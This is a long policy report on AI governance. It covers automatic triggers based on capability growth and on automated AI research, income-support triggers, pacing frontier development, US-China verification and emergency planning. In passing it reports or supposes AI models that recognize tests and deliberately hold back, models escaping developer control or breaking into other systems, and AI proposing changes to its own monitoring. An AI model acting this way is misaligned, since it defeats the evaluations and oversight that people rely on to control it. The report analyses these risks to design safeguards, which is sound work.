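
Suppose a government takes one month to detect that a model has reached a trigger, four months to decide what to do and six to put the response into effect. If the ability that the trigger is based on doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(11/*d*) during those 11 months.

IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a faster doubling time of about four months. The last row of the table shows a five-month trend at twice its speed, which means doubling every two and a half months.

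| Doubling time | Growth in 11 months | Trigger, as a share of the level feared | Growth in 7 months, with no time spent deciding | Trigger in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.0-fold | 34% | 2.0-fold | 50% |
| 5 months | 4.6-fold | 22% | 2.6-fold | 38% |
| 4 months | 6.7-fold | 15% | 3.4-fold | 30% |
| 2.5 months | 21-fold | 5% | 7.0-fold | 14% |

The figures from Fist and colleagues imply that the trigger has to be set at roughly a fifth to a third of the level that officials fear. If they fear a model that can carry out hacking operations that would take a person 50 hours, and the doubling time is five months, they must act when models can carry out 11-hour operations. The lower level is also easier to test for. In May 2026 METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so testers could have recognized a model that had reached 11 hours but not one that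 had reached 50.

Acting at 11 hours is also politically awkward for ministers, because the model in question will not yet have caused serious harm. As the last two columns show, a government that decides its response beforehand can wait until 19 hours to restrict developers and still be ready in time. This gives companies that dislike early restrictions a reason to support automatic ones.

### What "level" hides

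The calculation wrongly treats a test result as a measure of danger. A model that can do tasks twice as long will not necessarily do twice the damage. The damage depends on how many people can use the model, how easily they can get past its safeguards, and how well the targets defend themselves. A model that can do 11-hour tasks may already be able to ruin a hospital that runs old software, while one that can do 50-hour tasks may fail against a careful bank.

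Officials should therefore define the level they fear by the harm a system could do, such as "can shut down an ordinary hospital's network without human help," and then ask testers what score corresponds to it. That score will rise as hospitals improve their defenses, much as a city can wait longer to replace its flood barrier if it raises its sea wall.

The multiplication also works only for quantities that have room to grow. A test score of 50 percent can't increase 4.6-fold, and neither can the share of research that AI does.

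### A trigger for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic measured the first on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads," completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

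Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1 percent in March. Over 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5.

Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show how little time there might be. If the share grows in a straight line, it rises about four percentage points a month and reaches about 72 percent by July 2027, 11 months after the August measurement. New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens, then flattens near 100 percent. On such a curve through the same two points, the share passes 90 percent by February 2027. If a government took 11 months to respond to the August figure, there might be almost nothing left for people to lead by the time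 it acted.

The draft below therefore has two steps, so that most of the preparation is finished before the costly part begins. The numbers are suggestions.

| Part | AI R&D automation trigger |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of a frontier developer's AI R&D work at level 4 or 5, weighted by the staff time it would otherwise take. Outside evaluators sample the company's unredacted records every month. |
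| Threshold | Step one: 25 percent. Step two: 50 percent in two consecutive months, or any category of work at level 5, or a central estimate that the developer's models are improving at least 2.5 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. |
| Owner | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who must announce a crossing within seven days. Only the Commerce secretary can suspend the response, once, for 14 days, and with published reasons. |
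| Response | Step one: within 30 days, the developer files a plan for carrying out step two and rehearses it. Step two: within seven days, a named employee must approve each training run for a more capable model and each change that AI proposes to its own monitoring. The developer must also devote at least 20 percent of its R&D computing power to safety. |
| Expiry | Step two lapses after 180 days unless a new measurement confirms it. The whole trigger expires at the end of 2028 unless Congress renews it. |

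Anthropic would be past step one on the day the rule took effect. On the straight line it would reach 50 percent in February 2027, and on the S-shaped curve it did so in October 2026. (Congress could attach stronger pacing measures to the second step.)

Fist and colleagues similarly favor first defining the threshold at which automated research becomes severely risky, then giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer. The 20 percent requirement is a blunt version of this. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D computing power went to safety, according to Mint, though CNA notes that the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. The rule would need to specify what counts as safety work, or a developer could reach 20 percent by relabeling capability work.

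The main measure is also easy to game. A manager can turn work that AI "leads" into work on which it "collaborates" by adding a few more instructions to each request. Anthropic also based its estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated. The third condition in the threshold guards against gaming, because reclassifying work doesn't slow a company's progress.

That condition is hard to measure precisely. METR warned that the true speed-up at Anthropic could lie anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the law only set the threshold at "twice the earlier pace", Anthropic's lawyers could argue that the speed-up was 1.3 times and its critics that it was 3. The draft therefore specifies the central estimate.

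Evaluators also have to see the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to a government official with a duty of confidentiality.

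Even if AI that still needs supervision is only a tool, it could greatly speed up research, so the rule should not wait for level 5. METR (2026) judged that the argument in a risk report Anthropic published in February overlooked the possibility that AI could do this well before it could do all of the research. METR also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because its sample was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives another reason not to wait. It warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not good enough to track automated research.

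### A trigger for lost jobs

Income support can work in the same way. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company describes as "intentionally early and exploratory," proposes automatic help. According to the summary in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, governments would first make sure that existing programs such as unemployment insurance work at scale. They would then specify cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand once disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds." (Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job.) The summary doesn't define the thresholds.

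In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, made a more exact proposal for recessions. The government would start sending payments to individuals once the three-month average of the unemployment rate had risen at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The first year's payments would total about 0.7 percent of GDP, now more than $200 billion.

The biggest difference is that Sahm's rule applies whatever the cause, while OpenAI's version requires someone to work out which job losses AI caused, which may be impossible. A company that cuts 500 jobs after buying an AI system and losing a major customer could truthfully give either as the reason. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes the idea of adaptive safety nets but objects to tying help to "industry-specific displacement." It compares this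 to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct US program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, whose restrictive conditions kept many people out. The institute also wants AI companies to help pay.

OpenAI's proposal is better suited to lasting job losses. Sahm's formula is designed for recessions, which end. If unemployment rose from 4 percent to 7 and stayed there, the 12-month low would be 7 percent a year later, and the formula would no longer show a rise. The draft below uses Sahm's formula to start the support but a fixed baseline to end it.

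| Part | Income support trigger |
|---|---|
| Measure | The three-month averages of the national unemployment rate and of the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, whatever the cause of any change. |
| Threshold | Unemployment at least 0.5 percentage points above its 12-month low, or the employment share at least 1 point below its 12-month high. |
| Owner | The statistics agency publishes the figures and the treasury pays. Neither needs a minister's permission. |
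| Response | Within 30 days, unemployment benefits last 26 weeks longer, and anyone who takes a worse-paid job gets half the difference for up to two years. If unemployment rises a full point, every adult below a set income also gets a monthly payment. |
| Expiry | Support ends when both measures are within 0.2 points of where they stood before the rise began, or after 24 months unless the legislature extends it. The law itself lapses after five years. |

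In the United States, half a percentage point is roughly 850,000 people. If unemployment rose by 0.2 points every month, the average would cross the threshold in the fourth month, and the figures would be published in the fifth. That delay is acceptable for replacing income, especially since most people who had lost their jobs would already be receiving ordinary unemployment benefits, but it would be far too long for preventing a cyberattack.

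The employment share is included because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Neither measure would reflect a 22-year-old who stays at university because firms have stopped hiring beginners. If graduates are the most affected, the legislature will need a separate measure for them.

### When a model recognizes the test

Some models can now recognize a test and might hold back, which makes test results a weaker basis for triggers. Until recently, this awareness was one of several purely theoretical concerns, according to an interview in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

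The possibility that a model will recognize a test and hold back weakens low scores as evidence much more than high ones. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a good test misses the ability 10 percent of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If 40 percent of dangerous models would also recognize the test and hold back, the same result lowers the chance only to about 16 percent. But if the model shows the ability, officials learn just as much as they would if no models held back.

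A high score should therefore trigger the response, which a low score should never cancel. Testers can also make tests harder for a model to recognize by taking their tasks from real work. A second trigger, based on how much of its developer's research a model leads, can catch capabilities the tests miss. If a model leads half of that research but does poorly on research tests, someone should investigate the mismatch.

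### When someone moves the threshold

Companies and officials tend to find a threshold unreasonable when they are about to cross it. Mengesha observes that companies resist written triggers because they limit managers' discretion, which is valuable under competitive pressure. Governments are similarly tempted to resist them when the company about to cross the threshold is a national champion or a large employer.

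Some thresholds should change, for example if the test turns out to measure the wrong thing or every model gets the top score. A fair rule would let the owner tighten a threshold immediately but delay any loosening by six months, by which time the current case will be over. The owner should also have to name a replacement measure and publish the reasons for the change. A determined legislature could still repeal the trigger, but it would have to do so openly.

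### False alarms

Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. False alarms are also more likely than they seem. If a monthly test has a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and officials apply it to five developers, there is a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. If they require the same result two months in a row, the chance falls to about 2 percent, provided that the errors are independent. They often aren't, because a badly designed test will be wrong in the same way twice. Waiting the extra month also lets the ability grow by about another 15 percent, if it doubles every five months.

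The number of warnings required before acting should depend on how disruptive the response would be. Extra testing can start after one warning, but an order that idles a data center should require two, preferably from different kinds of evidence.

Incident triggers need particularly careful definition. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitors examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is nearly 700 a day, and if a rule treated each one as an incident, people would soon stop reading the reports. Anthropic's other monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

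Sahm's formula crossed the half-point threshold in July 2024, partly because more people had started looking for work, but no recession followed, so this looks like a false alarm. Her proposal would still have triggered payments. That would have been an expensive mistake, but the money would have gone to households, and the government could have stopped paying. Governments can accept a more sensitive trigger when the response is this easy to reverse.

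### Dangers nobody thought to measure

Triggers cover only the dangers they were written for. Mengesha describes two dangers for which company frameworks have no explicit triggers. One is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. The other is serious psychological harm among vulnerable people after long use of a chatbot.

Public health has a partial answer. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain named diseases and to assess any other worrying event by asking four questions: is its impact serious, is it unusual or unexpected, could it spread across borders, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours, even if the disease has no name yet.

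The conditions in an AI version could be that an event caused or nearly caused serious harm, that it surprised the people who built the system, that it could happen with other developers' models, and that the developer had trouble stopping it. OpenAI's July intrusion would have met at least two of these conditions as soon as anyone noticed it. The response would have to be general because no one can write a specific response to an unknown danger. The developer would preserve its records, delay any release of the model for 14 days and have its engineers meet with the agency's. Fourteen days is short enough for a company to survive a false alarm, and it gives the agency time to decide whether the event needs a trigger of its own.

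## Preparing to slow development while rivals continue

The most difficult response a trigger could set off is an order for every leading developer to slow down. This is called pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of some AI development without stopping all of it. A government that wanted to do this today would have few legal powers to use and no way to check whether a foreign rival was slowing down too.

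### What people proposed in 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Senior executives were among the signers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that slowing down would require, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down first. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign even if they doubted that the time had come, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

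In IFP's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three assumptions behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They find empirical support for rapid progress toward automation, but are less sure how dangerous automation would be or whether pacing would do more good than harm.

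It nevertheless proposed setting a risk threshold, then offering incentives to move effort to safer work, including spreading existing AI faster.

Governments could encourage companies to move research from capabilities to safety by taxing the computing power used to make models more capable. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research, with 94 percent of it going to more capable models. A 25 percent tax on that part would cost $2.35 billion, and the company could save $500 million by moving $2 billion of the work to safety. But a company that expected to earn trillions might just pay the tax, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's model suggests that a tax alone may not stop a developer that is wrongly confident. The scheme therefore probably needs a hard limit as well.

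Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a more detailed plan on November 30. In September he had proposed that outside evaluators work inside companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The November plan is an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five elements:

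- Developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model may not help build later frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
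- Regulators block models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

Amodei doesn't name the levels. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Critics such as Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, think Amodei's plan does too little (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

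Proposals to slow development also differ on what to limit. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability and safety to caps on computing power, while the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that decisions about whether to block a model will inevitably be disputed while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap avoids many of these disputes because inspectors can count chips, though an agency would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved. A government could reasonably use capability to decide when to slow development and computing power to decide how much to slow it.

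Risk assessments also depend on the company's good faith. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He doubts anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic has also slowed part of its own work by postponing pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland reports that, in his group's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though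 he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because most of the work that leads to them continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving existing models, then apply what they learn to the January run.

Pretraining is also a smaller part of AI development than it used to be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026. If progress were proportional to computing power, leaving 7 percent of it idle for 42 days would delay progress by about three days. This crude calculation comes so close to Lifland's estimate partly by luck, but it shows why delaying one stage can have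 such a small effect.

A short wait before using each new model for research has more effect. Lifland gives these median estimates, which have wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

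Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The estimates assume that a company applies the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer version, they also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

Each wait delays research by less than its full length, because the company keeps working with the previous model. Suppose the current model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 75-day wait, the company does research that would take 150 days without AI. It could have done the same work in 50 days with the new model, so the wait delays it by 25 days. If the next two models bring similar gains and similar waits, the total delay is about two and a half months.

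Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic's delay happened as described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that no one outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic's October share filing had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model from theft. The delay was probably real, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk, but a government could not base an agreement on this kind of evidence.

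The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time well. According to Diario TI, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others. If these staff make the next model much harder to steal, the public benefits even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only a few days. Officials assessing a slowdown should therefore ask what safety work it allowed as well as how many days it added.

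### The case against slowing down

Scott Kupor objects that foreign rivals would carry on. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has made two other objections.

In September, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that the two companies have a duopoly on the most advanced AI, that they could slow down without a new law, and that their exposure to lawsuits already gives them a reason to. He is partly right, since OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after it found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). But competition still discourages a company from slowing down alone, and OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements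 if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but that might break antitrust law, and Sacks accuses them of wanting to form a cartel. The concern is reasonable because a deal to delay new models could become a deal to keep prices high. Congress could permit agreements that cover only waiting periods and security and that expire after perhaps a year, with an official present at the companies' meetings.

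His other objection, in November, was that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture," meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the plan imposes fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small models businesses use. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Amodei's plan would apply only to frontier companies, which answers most of this objection. However, a company trying to become one would face the cost just as it became a serious competitor, so a legislature should phase the duties in. Exempting other companies also carries a risk, because small models that people can download and modify may have few safeguards.

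Delay also postpones benefits such as new medicines. Suppose more capable AI would bring forward treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. A three-month delay would lead to about 25,000 more deaths. It would prevent as many deaths, in expectation, if it made an engineered pandemic that would kill 50 million people 0.05 percentage points less likely. No one can estimate either effect well, and a delay that companies waste might not lower the risk at all. But 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and that businesses and researchers are far from exhausting what those models can do.

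A government that takes these objections seriously can still prepare, and should probably have the following ready:

- A law that lets a named official impose a wait or a cap on all frontier developers at once, for a fixed term.
- A record of the largest data centers, who uses them and for what.
- Inspectors who can read internal records, since no one outside a company can see whether its new model is doing research.
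- A list of safety projects that could use the freed staff and computing power within days.
- A written condition for ending the slowdown, such as independent testers failing to steal the model or evade its monitoring.

### How much of a lead a country can spend

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind on public models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Sacks once put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts."

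How fast China develops AI depends partly on how fast America does. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data after it gets cheaper. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as China's, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Training on American models' outputs may let China close about half of that lead.

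These figures give a rough idea of how much a cap on computing power would shorten the American lead. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. If the United States halved the computing power its companies used, that lead would shrink to just under 10 months. Copying would then recover 6.5 months for China if it saved as much time as it does now, or about 5 if it still closed half the gap. The American lead would be three to five months, down from 6.5. The estimate is crude because it assumes that past links between computing power and capability will hold, but halving computing power would not immediately give China the lead.

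Holding finished models back for safety tests reduces the American lead even less, because Chinese companies also have to wait to copy those models. ChinaTalk distinguishes this from pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the American companies. The delay would also widen the gap between the models available to the public and those inside the companies, which makes outside inspection more important.

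Qian doubts that any lead would make American policymakers comfortable. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, no one seemed to have a clear answer. She thinks China's other strengths distort the debate. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

A government can prepare to slow development by deciding in advance how large a lead over its rivals it needs to keep. If it decides that three months is enough and measures its lead at seven, it can give up four months. It should measure the lead again every quarter and include unreleased models, because Chinese and American companies may hold them back for different lengths of time.

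A few months may not be enough, though. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would require slowing down for many years, longer than any plausible American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China, then resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. A country acting alone can gain some time for security and testing, but if Lifland is right about how long the problem will take, it would need an agreement with its rivals to slow down for long enough.

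### Why a shared danger may not be enough

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study when an agreement to slow development might be possible. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Root then adds risks that accumulate and affect everyone, such as misuse or misaligned AI, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

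An example with invented numbers shows why. The table gives one country's payoff, and its rival faces the same choices.

| Its choice | Rival slows, no shared danger | Rival races, no shared danger | Rival slows, with shared danger | Rival races, with shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 |

The shared danger lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 for each country that races. Without that danger, racing is always better. With it, slowing is better if the rival slows (3 against 2.5), but racing is still better if the rival races (−1 against −1.5). Each country should therefore slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Both governments could fully understand the danger and still race because neither trusts the other to slow down.

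Racing is only one of the security problems that advanced AI creates. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) and warned that work on one can undermine work on another. The measures in the table are examples.

| Problem | A measure that helps | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| A country suddenly gains a decisive "wonder weapon" | Develop AI faster than the rival | Less time for safety testing, and a more frightened rival |
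| AI shifts economic and military power between countries | Adopt AI quickly in industry and the armed forces | Dependence on systems that may escape control |
| AI helps amateurs make weapons of mass destruction | Restrict access to capable models | Slower adoption, and so less national power |
| AI systems act on their own against human interests | Slow development | The chance that a rival gets the weapon first |
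| The competition itself leads to crises or war | Share information and show restraint | The rival may use both to catch up |

Amodei's plan involves several of these trade-offs. thezvi reports that, along with the speed limit, Amodei backs three bills to tighten controls on chips. Tighter controls would protect the American lead and so make it safer to slow down, but they could convince China that the slowdown is meant to keep it behind. A ministry should check any pacing proposal against all five problems before adopting it.

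### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy aims to get through the transition without disaster, above all a ruinous war with China. It deliberately tries neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace. In a RAND podcast (2026), they compare the transition to shooting unmapped rapids, where surviving matters more than finishing first and the government has only limited control over the current.

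The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack could destroy their weapons, which gave them a reason to fire early in a crisis. By the late 1960s, enough weapons could survive an attack that neither side had to fire first. The AI equivalent would be armed forces and infrastructure that can absorb an unexpected breakthrough. For example, if a Chinese AI system disabled a military's main communications network, a separate backup would give commanders time to find out what had happened before responding.

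The Rideout strategy makes it easier to slow down, because a country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less need to be first. The strategy is weaker against an AI system that escapes its developer. Backups would limit the damage, but deterring China would not stop the system. Rideout therefore needs the containment rules and speed limits that Frelinger and Mueller leave to others.

### A single state-run project

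Some people want the United States to put its most advanced AI development into one government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

The best argument for a single project is that it could be more careful. If two American companies are a month apart, the leader can stop for only a month before the other catches up. A merged project with a seven-month lead over China could spend several of those months on safety. It would also have only one set of secrets to protect, and officials could see its work directly instead of asking for reports.

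The dangers of a single national project are at least as large as its benefits. A government with sole control of the best AI would have enormous power over its own citizens, and a few officials might be able to use it in secret. There would be no rival laboratory to notice a bad safety method, and one successful spy could steal everything. China might also see the project as a bid for permanent dominance. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project would be hard to hide and would invite sabotage.

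A common limit on the pace of development offers much of the benefit of merging the developers, without the merger. If the law makes every American developer wait 75 days, none can get ahead of another by refusing to wait. The government could reserve direct control for a system too dangerous for any company to hold, and decide in advance which court and which congressional committee would supervise that control.

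### What China has said

China's official statements have focused more on international institutions than on the speed of development. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organization, possibly based in Shanghai. In June 2026 China's top diplomat said Beijing was "accelerating" work to set it up, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. China also agreed with the United States in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

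None of these statements includes an offer to slow AI development. An organization of this kind could host talks on the pace of development, but it could also mainly promote Chinese technology and standards. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and Trump said in September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China, so American planners have no recent example of Beijing refusing a serious offer. They could test Beijing's interest by proposing something small, such as an agreement to notify each other within 24 hours if an AI agent escapes and attacks computers in the other country.

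*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a far more ambitious agreement, in which the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years and take elaborate precautions against cheating. Semafor compares the scenario to a fairy tale. That may be a fair criticism of its politics, but the precautions are worth studying even for a much weaker agreement.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

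An agreement to slow development needs rules that inspectors can check. They could count the chips used for AI research if the agreement limited that number, but a ban on "unsafe" models would lead to long disputes over which models are unsafe. A waiting period is harder to check than a chip limit because the forbidden model may already be serving customers in the same data center, so inspectors would have to see what it was working on without learning how to build it.

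They would also need to know where the chips are. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could register each new chip at the factory and track its sale. But many chips are already in use, and smugglers have moved others, so each side would have to estimate how many the other had hidden.

Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that registered chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. The developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with this record and rerun small parts of the training to confirm that the record was true.

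Checking a random sample of chips works well if cheating involves many of them. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips and uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used for that run. But the method is better suited to detecting large training runs than the thousands of small experiments that make up much AI research.

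To find a secret data center, countries would rely on satellite images, electricity use, spies and employees willing to talk. If these give a 20 percent chance of discovery each month, a secret project that needs a year has a 93 percent chance of getting caught, but one that needs three months has only a 49 percent chance. An agreement to slow development therefore has to keep hidden stocks of chips small enough that cheating takes a long time. Countries also need to agree in advance how they will respond, because discovering cheating helps little if they then spend six months arguing about what to do.

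Fist and colleagues want the United States to prepare both the technology and the diplomacy now, so that it has the option of an agreement later. Governments could start with companies at home. If Anthropic and OpenAI can't show each other that they are observing a 14-day wait, the United States and China have little chance of showing each other that they are observing a longer one.

### Countries without a frontier developer

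Most governments can't slow frontier AI by regulating companies at home, but they can affect whether a slowdown works. A company facing a limit in the United States might move its research to a data center in the Gulf or Scandinavia. The host country could require large data centers to report who uses them, and agree not to accept work that another country has restricted as part of a slowdown.

The Netherlands has unusual influence because ASML, the only company that makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips, is Dutch. Other countries can offer inspectors, neutral testing sites or money for verification research, and can propose agreements. In late November Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Countries could sign such a pact quickly, but they would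 then have to turn the principle into rules that inspectors could check.

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Europe knows too little about frontier AI, lags behind its competitors, has limited leverage over the companies and countries that supply it, and has fragmented national and EU strategies. It recommends that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report" from someone with high political standing and technical credibility. The author would have help from a small team of experts and be free to reach independent conclusions. The report would cover how Europe could benefit economically while staying sovereign, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and strengthen international stability.

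The proposal allows about six months for the work and a special presentation to the European Council, where the heads of government meet. This is sensible because expert reports without a powerful sponsor often go unread. Negele and colleagues thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Given the forecasts of November 2026, the team should also plan for 2027 and 2028, when Europe would still depend on foreign models and chips.

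A smaller country could begin by working out which public services would fail if an American slowdown or export order cut off the models it uses, how long it would take to replace those models, and what it would want in return for supporting another country's limits. It might ask for guaranteed access to existing models during a slowdown, or for a place on the inspection teams. Both would be much easier to negotiate before the slowdown starts, while the larger countries still need its support.

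## Planning and rehearsing for an emergency

Governments would need months to negotiate a slowdown, but they might have only hours to decide what to switch off if an AI system began to damage hospitals or payment networks. Few have worked out how they would decide. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive research on preventing a loss of control over AI but very little on what to do after one begins. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, reports that no US federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Some laws now require companies to report AI incidents, but the group points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

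### What the plan contains

An emergency plan for AI has six main parts. The checks in the last column are suggestions.

| Part | What the government settles beforehand | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Which reports go to a single duty officer, at any hour | Send a test report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday |
| Authority to declare | One named official, two deputies, and how much evidence is enough | Ask three ministers separately who declares an emergency |
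| Contacts | People at each developer and cloud provider who can act as well as talk | Call them all and time the answers |
| Legal power | What the government can order, whom it can order, for how long, and who reviews the order | Read the draft order that lawyers have already approved |
| Communication | Who calls allies, who warns the public, and how to reach both if networks fail | Deliver a message without the internet |
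| Recovery | Which services return first, and who decides that a system may restart | Have one hospital work a morning without AI |

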